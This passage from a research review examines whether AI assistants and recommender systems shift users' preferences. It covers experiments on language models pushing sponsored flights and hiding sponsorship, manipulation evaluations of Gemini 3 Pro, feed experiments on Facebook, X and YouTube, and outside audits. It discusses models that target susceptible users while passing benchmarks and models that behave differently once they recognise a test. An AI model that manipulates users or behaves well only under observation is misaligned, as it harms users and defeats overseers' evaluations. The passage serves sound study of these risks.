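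They also varied the airline's commission and the user's wealth, and fitted the results to

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(*c*<sub>n</sub> − *c*<sub>s</sub>)/*w* + γ*rc*<sub>s</sub>

Here *c*<sub>s</sub> and *c*<sub>n</sub> are the prices of the sponsored and ordinary flights, *w* is the user's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. The number α measures the model's default tendency, β its sensitivity to the user's loss and γ its sensitivity to the company's gain. Most models responded to the user's loss but less consistently to the commission. A system that pursued the company's revenue should respond to both the size of the commission and the likelihood of a sale, so the results look more like compliance with an instruction than pursuit of revenue. Wu and colleagues caution that some models recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly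 make them recommend it more often.

When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's interest, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time.

A request from the user can work better. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero for the two GPT models. But users have to know to ask, and Maier and colleagues do not expect such tables to solve the problem of harmful products. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials.

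Maier and colleagues also show how easily errors in such a test can make models look much safer than they are. Like Wu and colleagues, they had a language model classify the replies. In their first version, the classifier's word limit was so low that it ran out while reasoning and never gave a verdict. They measured a 4.7% rate of sponsored recommendations, though the original results had led them to expect about 65%. Another error lowered the measured rate of concealed sponsorship to 3%, compared with about 96% in the original.

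A company can introduce an incentive through an instruction if it chooses the wording by results. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes an audit method for travel assistants, points out that an A/B test of bookings gives the same signal whether a message finds the traveller a better flight or steers them to a worse one with a higher commission. A company that tried twenty system prompts and kept the one that earned the most commission would be running an outer loop, even if it never retrained the model. This possibility has some practical importance because, as Maier and colleagues note, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026.

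### Undisclosed advertising and its readers

Wu and colleagues measured only what models wrote, but Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, studied the effect on readers in an experiment with 179 people. They built a chatbot that inferred each user's interests from the conversation and worked a relevant product into its replies. They randomly assigned participants to a version without advertising, one with unlabelled advertising or one with advertising labelled as sponsored. Participants spent about half an hour on writing and planning tasks and then answered questions.

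Most people who saw advertising noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertisements. Participants rated replies with unlabelled advertising as more credible and helpful than replies without advertising. Those who saw the labelled version found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive, though about half had not noticed the label. Once participants learned that a chatbot might advertise this way, many called the practice manipulative.

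These findings make users' ratings a doubtful safeguard, because participants gave the highest ratings to the version that concealed its purpose. A model trained on such ratings might learn to conceal advertising without being told to, though Tang and colleagues did not train one. They also did not test whether participants wanted the products more than before or still wanted them a week later. Twenty-seven participants asked the chatbot about an advertised product, which shows interest but not a lasting change in taste.

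### What developers' manipulation evaluations measure

Manipulation tests can measure a model's capability (how well it can influence people when it tries), its propensity (how often it uses manipulative techniques), and its effect on people (how far their beliefs or actions change). A model might be capable of manipulation but rarely use manipulative techniques, or use them often without success.

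Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks, in September 2025. The rules set a threshold, called a Critical Capability Level, which the company describes as exploratory. A model that reaches it might pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this threshold. The model influenced people more than material without AI did, but not significantly more than earlier models did.

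*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, investment and health. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talked to the model for at least five exchanges or read a set of cards. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. They instructed it to use manipulative techniques in one condition and not to deceive anyone in another.

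Afterwards, participants gave their view again and chose whether to act on it. They could sign a petition, for example, or give up part of their payment to donate to a cause, invest in a fund or try a food supplement. The petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants did not know this when they decided.

In the public-policy studies, the model used at least one of eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views or led them to sign or donate. Both changed people's views more often than the cards did. A developer who cut manipulative replies by two thirds would therefore have no reason to assume that the model had become less influential.

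Results varied by subject and country. On investment, the model told to manipulate strengthened more people's views than the model given only the goal. On health, the model given only the goal strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. Results from India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may not predict effects in another.

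The baseline cards were also one-sided, so the comparison measures how much more influential the model was than slanted reading material, not how far either moved people from the views they would otherwise have held. The 8.8% figure is not the rate of manipulation in ordinary use, because the model had a hidden goal in both conditions.

The studies also measured beliefs and choices immediately after the conversation. Participants then watched a video explaining the deception and had to answer questions about it. This protects them but makes lasting change hard to study. To test whether an effect lasted a month, researchers would have to delay the explanation and leave people with views they got from the model.

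*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports an external test of whether models would agree to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. This is consistent with Google DeepMind's finding that the same model was below the company's threshold, because a model can be willing to write propaganda without being unusually good at it.

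None of these evaluations measures lasting preference change or whether training gives a model an incentive to cause it. In each, a person supplies the goal. That suits the risk Google DeepMind (2026) describes, the misuse of a model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically. Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* also lists harmful manipulation under misuse. To look for the incentive, a developer would have to compare models before and after training on approval, as Williams and colleagues did, but with its own reward signals and with users whose responses match those of real people.

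### When a model recognises the test

A test of behaviour is informative only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. The targeting model of Williams and colleagues harmed users whose descriptions contained certain cues, but it passed benchmarks because their questions contained no such cues. It could pass without detecting that it was being tested. A more capable model might detect a test from an artificial scenario or an unusual system prompt, and behave well for that reason.

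Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation, and a model manipulates them whenever it does not suspect a test. If it never suspects one, a tester who runs 500 conversations with a representative mix of users should see about ten cases, and would almost certainly see at least one. If the model recognises 90% of the conversations as tests and behaves well in them, the expected number falls to one, and the tester has a 37% chance of seeing none. Running more conversations would make detection more likely, unless the model recognised every test.

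Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse than it would with real users. A model that identifies an invented flight shop as fictional might promote the expensive ticket because no real customer will pay for it. Either way, the tester learns how the model behaves in tests and still has to make an assumption about how it behaves with users.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro states that the model solved 3 of 11 challenges in situational awareness, which is a model's grasp of its own circumstances, and 1 of 4 in stealth. These scores suggest that its ability to deceive a tester deliberately was limited in November 2025. They do not measure how often it recognised the manipulation studies as tests. The participants in those studies were real people who wrote as users do, but a system prompt that assigns a hidden goal could have revealed to the model that it was being tested.

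A developer can reduce the problem by replaying conversations from real use, with the system prompt unchanged, and comparing the new model's replies with the old one's. These conversations contain the cues that a model would respond to if it targeted particular users, and few signs of a test. OpenAI noticed the fault in its GPT-4o update within days by watching real use, after its prepared tests had missed it. Outside testers usually have no such conversations to replay.

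## Randomised experiments with real users

Randomised experiments can measure preference changes in real people, whereas tests of language models and simulated users examine only the systems. Researchers assign people by chance to different systems, so if the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the systems must have caused the difference. The comparison group also provides a measured baseline, which a forecast would have to estimate. Researchers have used this method to study displayed ratings, political feeds and how people train their own recommenders.

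### Ratings that follow a false prediction

Some sites show a prediction of how the user will rate each film or song. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Cosley and colleagues (2003) asked people to re-rate films while showing them predictions, some of which the researchers had falsified. People's ratings moved towards the prediction whether or not it was accurate. Participants could also sense that something was wrong with a manipulated system. Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad* quotes Konstan, one of the researchers, as saying that lying to users gains a system some influence in the short term but loses their trust in the long term.

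Someone who rates a film from memory may be unsure how much they liked it and take the prediction as a hint. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, reduced this uncertainty by asking people to rate television programmes immediately after watching them. The ratings still moved, in proportion to how much the predictions had been falsified. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, review this work and later experiments with films, songs and jokes. On a five-star scale, each star by which a prediction is falsified shifts the average rating by about 0.35 stars. Viewers who would have given a programme 3 stars give it about 3.35 on average if the site predicts 4.

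It is less clear whether people's tastes changed or only their ratings. The best evidence that the effect goes beyond ratings comes from experiments in which participants named their own price for songs, from 0 to 99 cents. Raising the predicted rating by one star raised what they were willing to pay by almost 20%, even when they had to sample the song first. But the effect shrank when the site showed its prediction as a graphic and asked for a number in return, and it disappeared when people saw a list of recommended items with no predicted ratings. If being recommended an item were enough to make people like it more, those lists should have had an effect too.

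Adomavicius and colleagues add that little research has examined whether the effect lasts even a day. The experiments therefore show that a displayed number changes the value people report and the price they offer at that moment, but they don't show a lasting change in taste. Also, a feed that just plays the next video displays no such number.

Recommendations can also change what people consume without changing what they like. A recommendation may bring a film to someone's attention, or it may raise their estimate of how good the film would be. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* describes a field experiment designed to separate these two effects on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. The researchers randomised recommendations film by film for each user and asked users what they expected of films they had not seen. Researchers who recorded only what users watched could mistake either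 effect for a change in taste.

### Switching feeds during an election

The largest field experiments measured political attitudes. These include beliefs about events, but also preferences, such as which problems people want a government to tackle.

Academics working with Meta ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports one experiment on 23,377 Facebook users. The researchers reduced these users' exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third. The users then saw more from sources on the other side and less uvincil language, but the researchers found no measurable effect on eight attitudes they had chosen in advance. These included ideological extremity, belief in false claims and affective polarisation, which is the gap between how people feel about their own party and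 the other one.

In another of these experiments, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. People used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. According to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Guess and colleagues measured affective polarisation between two weeks and three months after the experiment began.

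### A more slanted YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with recommendations collected from the real site. In three of their four studies, each participant started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose the next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. For one group, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched. The other group saw two from each side. Participants answered one survey a week before the experiment and another afterwards. The fourth study tested the "rabbit hole" theory by assigning people to sequences of videos that either became steadily more extreme or stayed at the same level.

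The four studies had 8,883 participants in total. The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but barely changed their attitudes. The choice of opening video did affect moderates' attitudes, so the surveys could detect some kinds of persuasion. This makes the null result for recommendations more informative.

Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects of long exposure or on small, susceptible groups. They also cite an experiment by Haroon and colleagues that followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users over time. Nudges towards balanced news led those users to watch more of it, again without a detectable effect on attitudes.

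### Switching X's algorithm on

Most people in the Meta experiments had already used an algorithmic feed for years, so the researchers could test only the effects of removing or altering it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. Of the 4,965 American users in the main sample, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

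The table gives the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with users who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
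| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. On an index that combined the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). A standard deviation measures how much people's answers differ from one another. Neither change affected partisanship or affective polarisation.

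Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and political activists and fewer by news organisations, and people who switched to it began to follow conservative activists. At the end of the experiment, these people's chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People still follow the same accounts after the algorithm is turned off, so an experiment that only turns it off may show no effect even if the algorithm had earlier changed their views.

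This explanation fits the data, but the experiment does not prove it. People who had chosen the chronological feed might differ from others in ways that make them easier to influence. The results held when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on age, education and similar traits, but reweighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. The effects appeared to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

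### How much the null results rule out

These experiments could miss some of a feed's influence, partly because some attitudes change slowly. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers on the X study works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift more readily than party identity, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. However, feelings about the parties can change sooner. Gauthier and colleagues point to another experiment on X, in which researchers used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 participants for ten days. Those who saw fewer such posts felt warmer towards the opposing party by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale. Because the researchers deliberately changed the ranking of these posts, the experiment shows that a feed can have this effect, but not whether a platform's own algorithm does.

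Average effects may also be too small to detect. The confidence interval for the X index implies that an experiment with the same precision would detect a true effect of 0.05 standard deviations only about one time in five. An experiment can also miss an effect confined to a few people, since moving 2% of users by a full standard deviation would raise the average by only 0.02 standard deviations.

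The choice of comparison also matters. Users whose exposure to like-minded sources was cut by a third still had two-thirds of it. Experiments that took people off Facebook altogether found somewhat larger effects. Gauthier and colleagues report that deactivation in 2018 reduced political polarisation, and that deactivation during the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, though the second result did not meet the significance threshold its researchers had set in advance. Those experiments estimate the effect of the whole platform, including friends' posts and time spent online, so they provide little evidence about the ranking algorithm.

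None of the experiments captures how an algorithm affects what people post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about the Meta experiments. If ranking rewards angry posts, people write more of them, and a user who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts written for the algorithm. In the paper's own Twitter study, users felt warmer towards their political side and colder towards the other after reading posts selected by the engagement-based algorithm than after reading posts from a chronological feed. The study measured these feelings after each post, and the paper says that lasting effects remain unclear.

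These explanations do not make the null results evidence for the theory, because each proposes an effect that the experiment did not find. Three months on Facebook is not a trivial exposure, and the YouTube recommendations were deliberately more slanted than the balanced ones they were compared with. Together, the null results are good evidence against the claim that ordinary recommendations quickly radicalise the average user. They are weaker evidence about the effects of several years of use, and weaker still about tastes outside politics, which none of these feed experiments set out to measure.

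### Users who train their recommender

In Shirali's model, some users refuse items they would enjoy in order to steer what the platform shows them later. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real people adapt their behaviour in this way, using a music player they had built (*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, 2024).

The 657 participants in the final sample listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The researchers told half of them that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and told the others that the study was about the general population's taste in music. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and told a third group nothing about it. In fact the player chose songs at random for everyone, so neither the songs nor the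 participants' tastes differed systematically between the groups.

Participants who had heard that likes and dislikes mattered used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard that listening time mattered. Those who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and listened to each song for less time. Cen and colleagues interpret this as an investment in which these participants gave up some enjoyment during the session to teach the algorithm more about their taste.

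One objection is that participants did what they thought the researchers wanted. This could explain why people used the like button more after reading that likes mattered. It explains less well why they used it less after reading about listening time, since those instructions did not mention likes, or why promising recommendations changed behaviour that no instruction mentioned. One result fits poorly with the theory that users adapt their behaviour to shape their recommendations. People who expected recommendations should have had more reason to act on information about the algorithm, but they did not respond to it more strongly than the others. Cen and colleagues suggest that participants brought assumptions from services such as Spotify, where they may have learned that likes matter most.

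In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described doing something similar on real platforms. That figure is rough, because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions and its results varied widely. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk music. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed, for fear of getting too many like them.

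Random assignment alone does not show whether a new recommender has changed users' preferences or only how they try to steer it. Suppose a platform tests a new recommender and its users click "like" 20% more often than the comparison group. They may have come to enjoy the content more, or they may dislike the new selections and be trying harder to correct them. Cen and colleagues found that small changes in wording altered behaviour, so a redesigned button or a news story about the algorithm could do the same. A better measure would give both groups the same items at the end of the trial, tell them truthfully that their choices will not affect future recommendations, and compare what they choose. Even then, habits formed while steering the old system might carry over.

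### The sceptical case

Sceptics of Stuart Russell's argument can accept that a sufficiently capable system would learn to change its users, but still doubt that current recommenders do. Making a person more predictable is hard because people's tastes depend on their friends, work, age and mood, and one app controls few of these. A recommender can usually gain far more by finding something the user already likes. Any gain from changing the user would be hard to distinguish from the gains from better matching and the random variation in people's behaviour.

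The experiments support this view. Researchers who set out to change people's political exposure, with full control of the feed, mostly failed to change their attitudes. An algorithm that could discover such influence only by accident, while optimising for clicks, would presumably be even less likely to change them.

The sceptic can also explain some apparent successes without any change in taste. If YouTube introduces someone to a woodworking channel and they watch every episode, they may have discovered something they would always have enjoyed. The people who began to follow conservative activists on X might likewise have found accounts that suited views they already held. These cases count as preference shifts in the broad sense, but they fall short of what Russell described. The change in opinions about Zelensky and the Trump investigations is harder to explain this way, although new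 information, true or false, could account for much of it.

The best reply is that a gain too small to see in one person can be easy to detect across millions. Suppose users click ten times a day on average, with a standard deviation of three, and a change in taste adds 0.01 clicks. In a test with five million users in each group, chance would rarely produce a difference larger than 0.004 clicks. The company's selection process could therefore detect the gain, even though no user would notice it and an academic experiment of ordinary size would be too small to reveal it.

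This reply does not fully answer the comparison with matching. If one version of a recommender gains 0.1 clicks by matching better and another gains 0.01 by changing tastes, the company will keep the better matcher. Selection would favour influence only if the versions matched about equally well, or if one version both matched better and changed tastes. These cases might become more common as matching improves and the easy gains run out, but that is a conjecture. Testing it would require estimating both gains on the same platform, which the published experiments did not attempt.

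### Why an effect is not an incentive

The experiments with predicted ratings show how the same influence can create an incentive under one score but not another. If the site predicts 4 stars for the viewer who would give a programme 3, she gives 3.35 and the error is 0.65. If it predicts 3, she gives 3 and the error is zero. A system trained to minimise this error therefore has no incentive to exaggerate, although it can influence her. But if a shop earns a share of what customers pay, its system gains from exaggerating, because an extra star in the predicted rating raises a customer's offer for a song from 50 cents to about 60. An experiment that measured only how much predictions influence people's responses would find an effect in both cases.

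The X experiment doesn't establish an incentive either. Switching on the algorithm increased engagement and made people's opinions more conservative, but engagement might have risen without the change in opinion. The algorithm favours posts that attract many likes and comments, and some of those posts may persuade people as a side effect. Gauthier and colleagues also note that the results depend on the platform owner's preferences. To establish an incentive, a researcher would have to show that the change in people's opinions caused them to produce a higher score.

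A null result does not rule out an incentive either. An experiment on a platform that had only ever shown item A in the ten-round example would correctly find no shift, even though the incentive to show B was present. The system might also have changed something the survey did not measure. For example, a survey on gun control would not detect that a video platform had made its users less patient with long videos.

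### A trial that varies the objective

The feed experiments compared an algorithm with a chronological feed, or altered the content of a feed directly. None changed what a recommender was trained to maximise. To learn about incentives, a company would need to assign users at random to recommenders that had the same catalogue, interface, model size and starting data, and differed only in training horizon. One type would train on the next click and the other on engagement over the following 90 days. Each recommender would learn only from its own users, since one trained on everyone's clicks would adapt to tastes that another had changed.

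A difference in preferences between the groups would show that the objective mattered. It would not show that the change in preferences paid. For that, the company could freeze the recommenders after six months, delete what they had stored about individuals, and reassign half of each group to the other type. An invented result, in clicks per session, might look like this:

| Recommender for the first six months | Now served by the next-click type | Now served by the 90-day type |
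|---|---|---|
| Next-click type | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| 90-day type | 10.3 | 10.5 |

The 90-day type gets 0.2 more clicks from users with the same history because it selects items better. But people who spent six months with it click 0.3 times more whichever system serves them now, so that part of the gain comes from a change in the users. The change could be a stronger habit or a longer list of followed accounts rather than a new taste, so the trial would also need to use the common set of items described above and reset follow lists to their original state. The company would then subtract any clicks the 90-day type lost while causing the change. If the total was still positive, the present incentive would also be positive.

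Each type would have to include several recommenders, trained separately. With only one of each, a trial with ten million users would measure the difference between the two programs precisely but provide little evidence about the difference between the two objectives, because a quirk in one training run could explain the result. If the shift appeared in most 90-day runs and few next-click runs, this would be evidence that the longer horizon reveals the incentive.

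The longer horizon might also improve accuracy, which can speed up drift on its own. Adding a third type of system with similar accuracy, trained with a path-specific score, would help separate the effect of accuracy from that of the incentive, as in the simulated news service. Calculating that score requires a good simulation of users, so this part of the trial would have the same weaknesses as the forecasts.

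A similar design could test the outer loop. Engineers would train twenty candidate recommenders, choose one by its results in users' first session and another by its results over three months, and deploy the two to separate groups of users. They would repeat this with fresh sets of candidates. If the recommenders chosen on three-month results regularly shifted preferences more than those chosen on first-session results, selection would reveal an incentive that might not have been apparent from the candidates' own training.

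Such a trial raises an ethical problem because it tests whether a system changes people in ways they might reject. Participants should know this before they agree, and should be able to say which changes they would welcome. But people who know that a recommender may change them could behave differently, so every group would need the same description of the trial. A null result would apply only to the recommenders, users and period tested, and a six-month trial could miss a slower change.

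Gauthier and colleagues could work without X's cooperation because the app offered two feeds, but outsiders cannot set a recommender's training horizon. A platform such as YouTube, with its automated outer loop, already has much of what it would need for such an experiment. It would have to add measures of preference to the tests in that loop and swap users between recommenders at the end.

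## Outside measurement and audits of deployed platforms

Outsiders can study what a deployed recommender does, although they cannot choose what the platform trains it to maximise. They can analyse users' public ratings, run automated accounts that imitate users, and rearrange what volunteers see in their own browsers. Researchers have tried these methods on Amazon, YouTube and Google. European Union law also gives regulators, auditors and some researchers access to information that these methods cannot provide.

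### Twenty years of Amazon book ratings

According to one theory, companies make their users easier to predict by making it harder for them to change their preferences. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) tested whether this had happened to Amazon's book customers between 1998 and 2018. The study used "barrier to exit", a measure that Rakova and Chowdhury introduced in 2019 and demonstrated on film ratings.

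The calculation begins with a score for a reader's interest in a category, such as thrillers, in each quarter of a year:

*c* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *m*<sub>*j*</sub>*r*<sub>*j*</sub>

Here *r*<sub>*j*</sub> is the reader's rating of book *j*, from 1 to 5, and *m*<sub>*j*</sub> is how well the book fits the category, from 0 to 1. Rystrøm estimated the fit from how often Amazon's category labels appear together. The reader's normal range is within two standard deviations of their recent average score. A reader has changed preference if their score goes from above this range to below it, and the barrier to exit is the sum of the scores in between.

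Suppose a reader's normal range for thrillers is 5 to 20, and their scores in successive quarters are 30, 12, 10, 8 and 1. Their barrier to exit is 12 + 10 + 8 = 30. A reader whose scores are 30, 12 and 1 has a barrier of 12. By this measure, the first reader needed more effort to show the system that their taste had changed.

The public dataset contained about 51 million ratings by 15 million people. Rystrøm kept readers with more than 20 ratings, of whom about 51,000 had changed preference in this sense. After adjusting for differences between readers and categories, and for how many books each reader rated during the change, the study found that the barrier rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over 20 years.

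Amazon's recommender is only one possible cause, and Rystrøm concludes that the study found no "smoking gun". The site grew enormously, so the people who rated books in 2018 may have differed from those in 1998. A larger catalogue could also have given thriller fans more reason to stay with thrillers. The dataset has few observations from the early years, which makes the long-term trend less certain. Rystrøm adds that Amazon's system probably learns mainly from purchases and browsing, which the dataset leaves out, and that very active reviewers may not represent other customers.

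As written, the formula also gives five thrillers rated one star the same total score as one thriller rated five stars. A reader who had come to dislike thrillers but kept reviewing them would therefore appear to strongly prefer them.

A comparison group can change how an auditor interprets a trend. Rystrøm cites a 2014 study of the film site MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that the films users encountered became slightly less varied over time. The narrowing was smaller among users who followed the site's recommendations than among those who did not. An auditor who saw only the overall trend might have blamed the recommender.

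### Bots that copy real YouTube users

Some earlier studies of YouTube recorded what real people watched but not what they would have watched without recommendations. Others sent bots to follow recommendations but had no matching person who ignored them. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined records of real people's viewing with bots.

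They drew on the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans and selected viewing histories from 125 users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same 60 videos, so that the recommender had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others switched to simple rules:

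- watch the first video in the sidebar
- watch a random one of the top 30 sidebar videos
- watch a random one of the top 15 homepage videos

The researchers repeated the procedure up to three times for each history, which took about 445 days' worth of viewing. They scored each video's partisanship based on its channel.

On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the real user. The difference was small for centrist users. It grew by 0.002 to 0.003 points for each far-right video among the first 60, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, so ten more such videos would widen it by about 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations. The pattern also held after a burst of far-right viewing, which earlier work had suggested might lead the recommender to offer more far-right videos. An experiment with far-left users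 gave similar results.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating influence. This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube was leading these users towards more partisan videos than they were already choosing. It is much weaker evidence about where their preferences came from. The study defines preference as

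preference = what the real user watched − what the rule-following bot watched

But the real users had watched those videos on a site that was already making recommendations. In the ten-round example, suppose a platform gives someone a taste for item B before a researcher begins recording. The bot that copies this person chooses B. If the recommender then offers a mixture of A and B, the rule-following bots choose B less often, and the formula counts the difference as an effect of the user's preference. Researchers cannot learn from the bots how the taste arose, because the bots have no tastes for a recommender to change.

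In a second experiment, bots imitated far-right viewers and then switched to the history of a moderate viewer. Far-right videos largely disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos of the switch, whether the bot had first watched 30 or 120 videos as a far-right viewer. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still offered some far-right videos after 90 moderate ones. The sidebar's quick adjustment is some evidence that the recommender does not act to preserve old preferences, though a recommender could adapt just as quickly to a taste it had itself created.

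The results apply only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to reduce viewing of borderline content. They also exclude viewing on phones. The bots compressed months of activity into two or three days, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge that a slower experiment might have produced different results.

### Measuring the power to steer

Instead of asking what a recommender has done, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, ask how much a firm could change its users' behaviour by changing its algorithm. They define performative power as

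*P* = sup<sub>*f*∈*F*</sub> (1/|*U*|) Σ<sub>*u*∈*U*</sub> E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*))]

where *F* is the set of changes the firm could make and *U* is the set of users. The investigator chooses what *z*(*u*) records about user *u*, such as daily minutes of political video, and *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*) is what it would be if the firm made change *f*. The formula averages the size of the effect over all users and takes the change with the largest average (the symbol "sup" stands for this maximum or, if no single change attains it, for the limit).

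Suppose four users watch 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes a day. One possible change would add 5 minutes for everyone. Another would add 15 minutes for the first two users and subtract 15 for the other two. If these are the only options, performative power is 15 minutes, even though the second change leaves the group's total the same.

The definition takes the largest effect, so measuring the effect of any single change gives a lower bound on the firm's power. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) used this fact to study online search in *An engine not a camera*. Their question came from a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017. Google had demoted rival shopping-comparison services in its results, often by several positions, and displayed its own service in prominent boxes.

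The researchers built a browser extension that rearranged search results before a volunteer saw them, choosing an arrangement at random for each search. Over five months, it recorded about 57,000 searches by more than 80 people.

| Change to a page of Google results | Fall in clicks on the result that was originally first |
|---|---|
| Swap it with the second result | 42% |
| Swap it with the third result | More than 50% |
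| Move it down and add advertisements or shopping boxes | 66% |

The last figure is an average over searches where Google naturally shows such elements. If the top result normally received 40 clicks in every 100 searches, swapping it with the second would reduce that to about 23. The effect on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, appeared to be larger, but the volunteers used Bing too rarely for a precise estimate.

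The researchers measured these large effects on behaviour without Google's cooperation, but the effects do not show that anyone's preferences changed. A person looking for shoes may click on the first shop listed because it is first, and still want the same shoes afterwards. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues observe that if stable preferences alone determined clicks, the arrangement would have no effect. Their experiment is therefore further evidence that clicks are a poor measure of preferences.

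The same technique could measure preference change if researchers used an extension to alter volunteers' feeds for months and then offered everyone in the study the same choices. The extension could reorder or hide what the platform had sent, but it could not retrain the platform's recommender on a different objective.

### Why power is not an incentive

Hardt and colleagues point out that an investigator can measure performative power without knowing the firm's objective or whether the firm achieves it. This makes the measure practical for outsiders, but they cannot use it to establish that the firm has an incentive to change users' preferences. For example, a search engine might be able to make many people interested in sailing but gain nothing from doing so.

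Power does limit how much a firm can gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues prove, under a condition on the error function, that

PR(θ<sub>SL</sub>) ≤ PR(θ<sub>PO</sub>) + 4*L*<sub>*z*</sub>*P*

The left side is the performative risk of a model trained on past data, and θ<sub>PO</sub> is the performatively optimal model. *L*<sub>*z*</sub> measures how fast the error changes with the data. A firm with no power therefore has no present incentive to steer.

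The limit can be far above the true gain. In the earlier click-forecast example, the platform forecast 75%, and no other forecast could move the click rate by more than 15 percentage points, so the platform's power was 0.15. With squared error, *L*<sub>*z*</sub> is at most 1, and the formula gives a limit of 0.6, while the platform's actual gain from steering was 0.0042. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that the limit need not be tight.

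Experiments also give only a lower bound on a firm's power over its users, whereas ruling out an incentive requires showing that this power is very small whatever change the firm might make. Testing every possible change to a recommender is impossible, so an upper bound has to come partly from theory. In one simplified market that Hardt and colleagues analyse, two competing firms with interchangeable services have no power. But the users in that model deliberately adapt to an algorithm and leave as soon as a rival offers them more. People who do not notice that an app is changing their tastes lack that reason to leave.

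The 2022 paper by Hardt and colleagues also helps explain why an auditor should look beyond training. It associates training on past data with learning, and choosing models by A/B tests with optimisation that can benefit from steering users. The concern is that product testing can act as an outer loop that rewards steering, and outsiders cannot determine whether it does by watching the product.

### What European law requires

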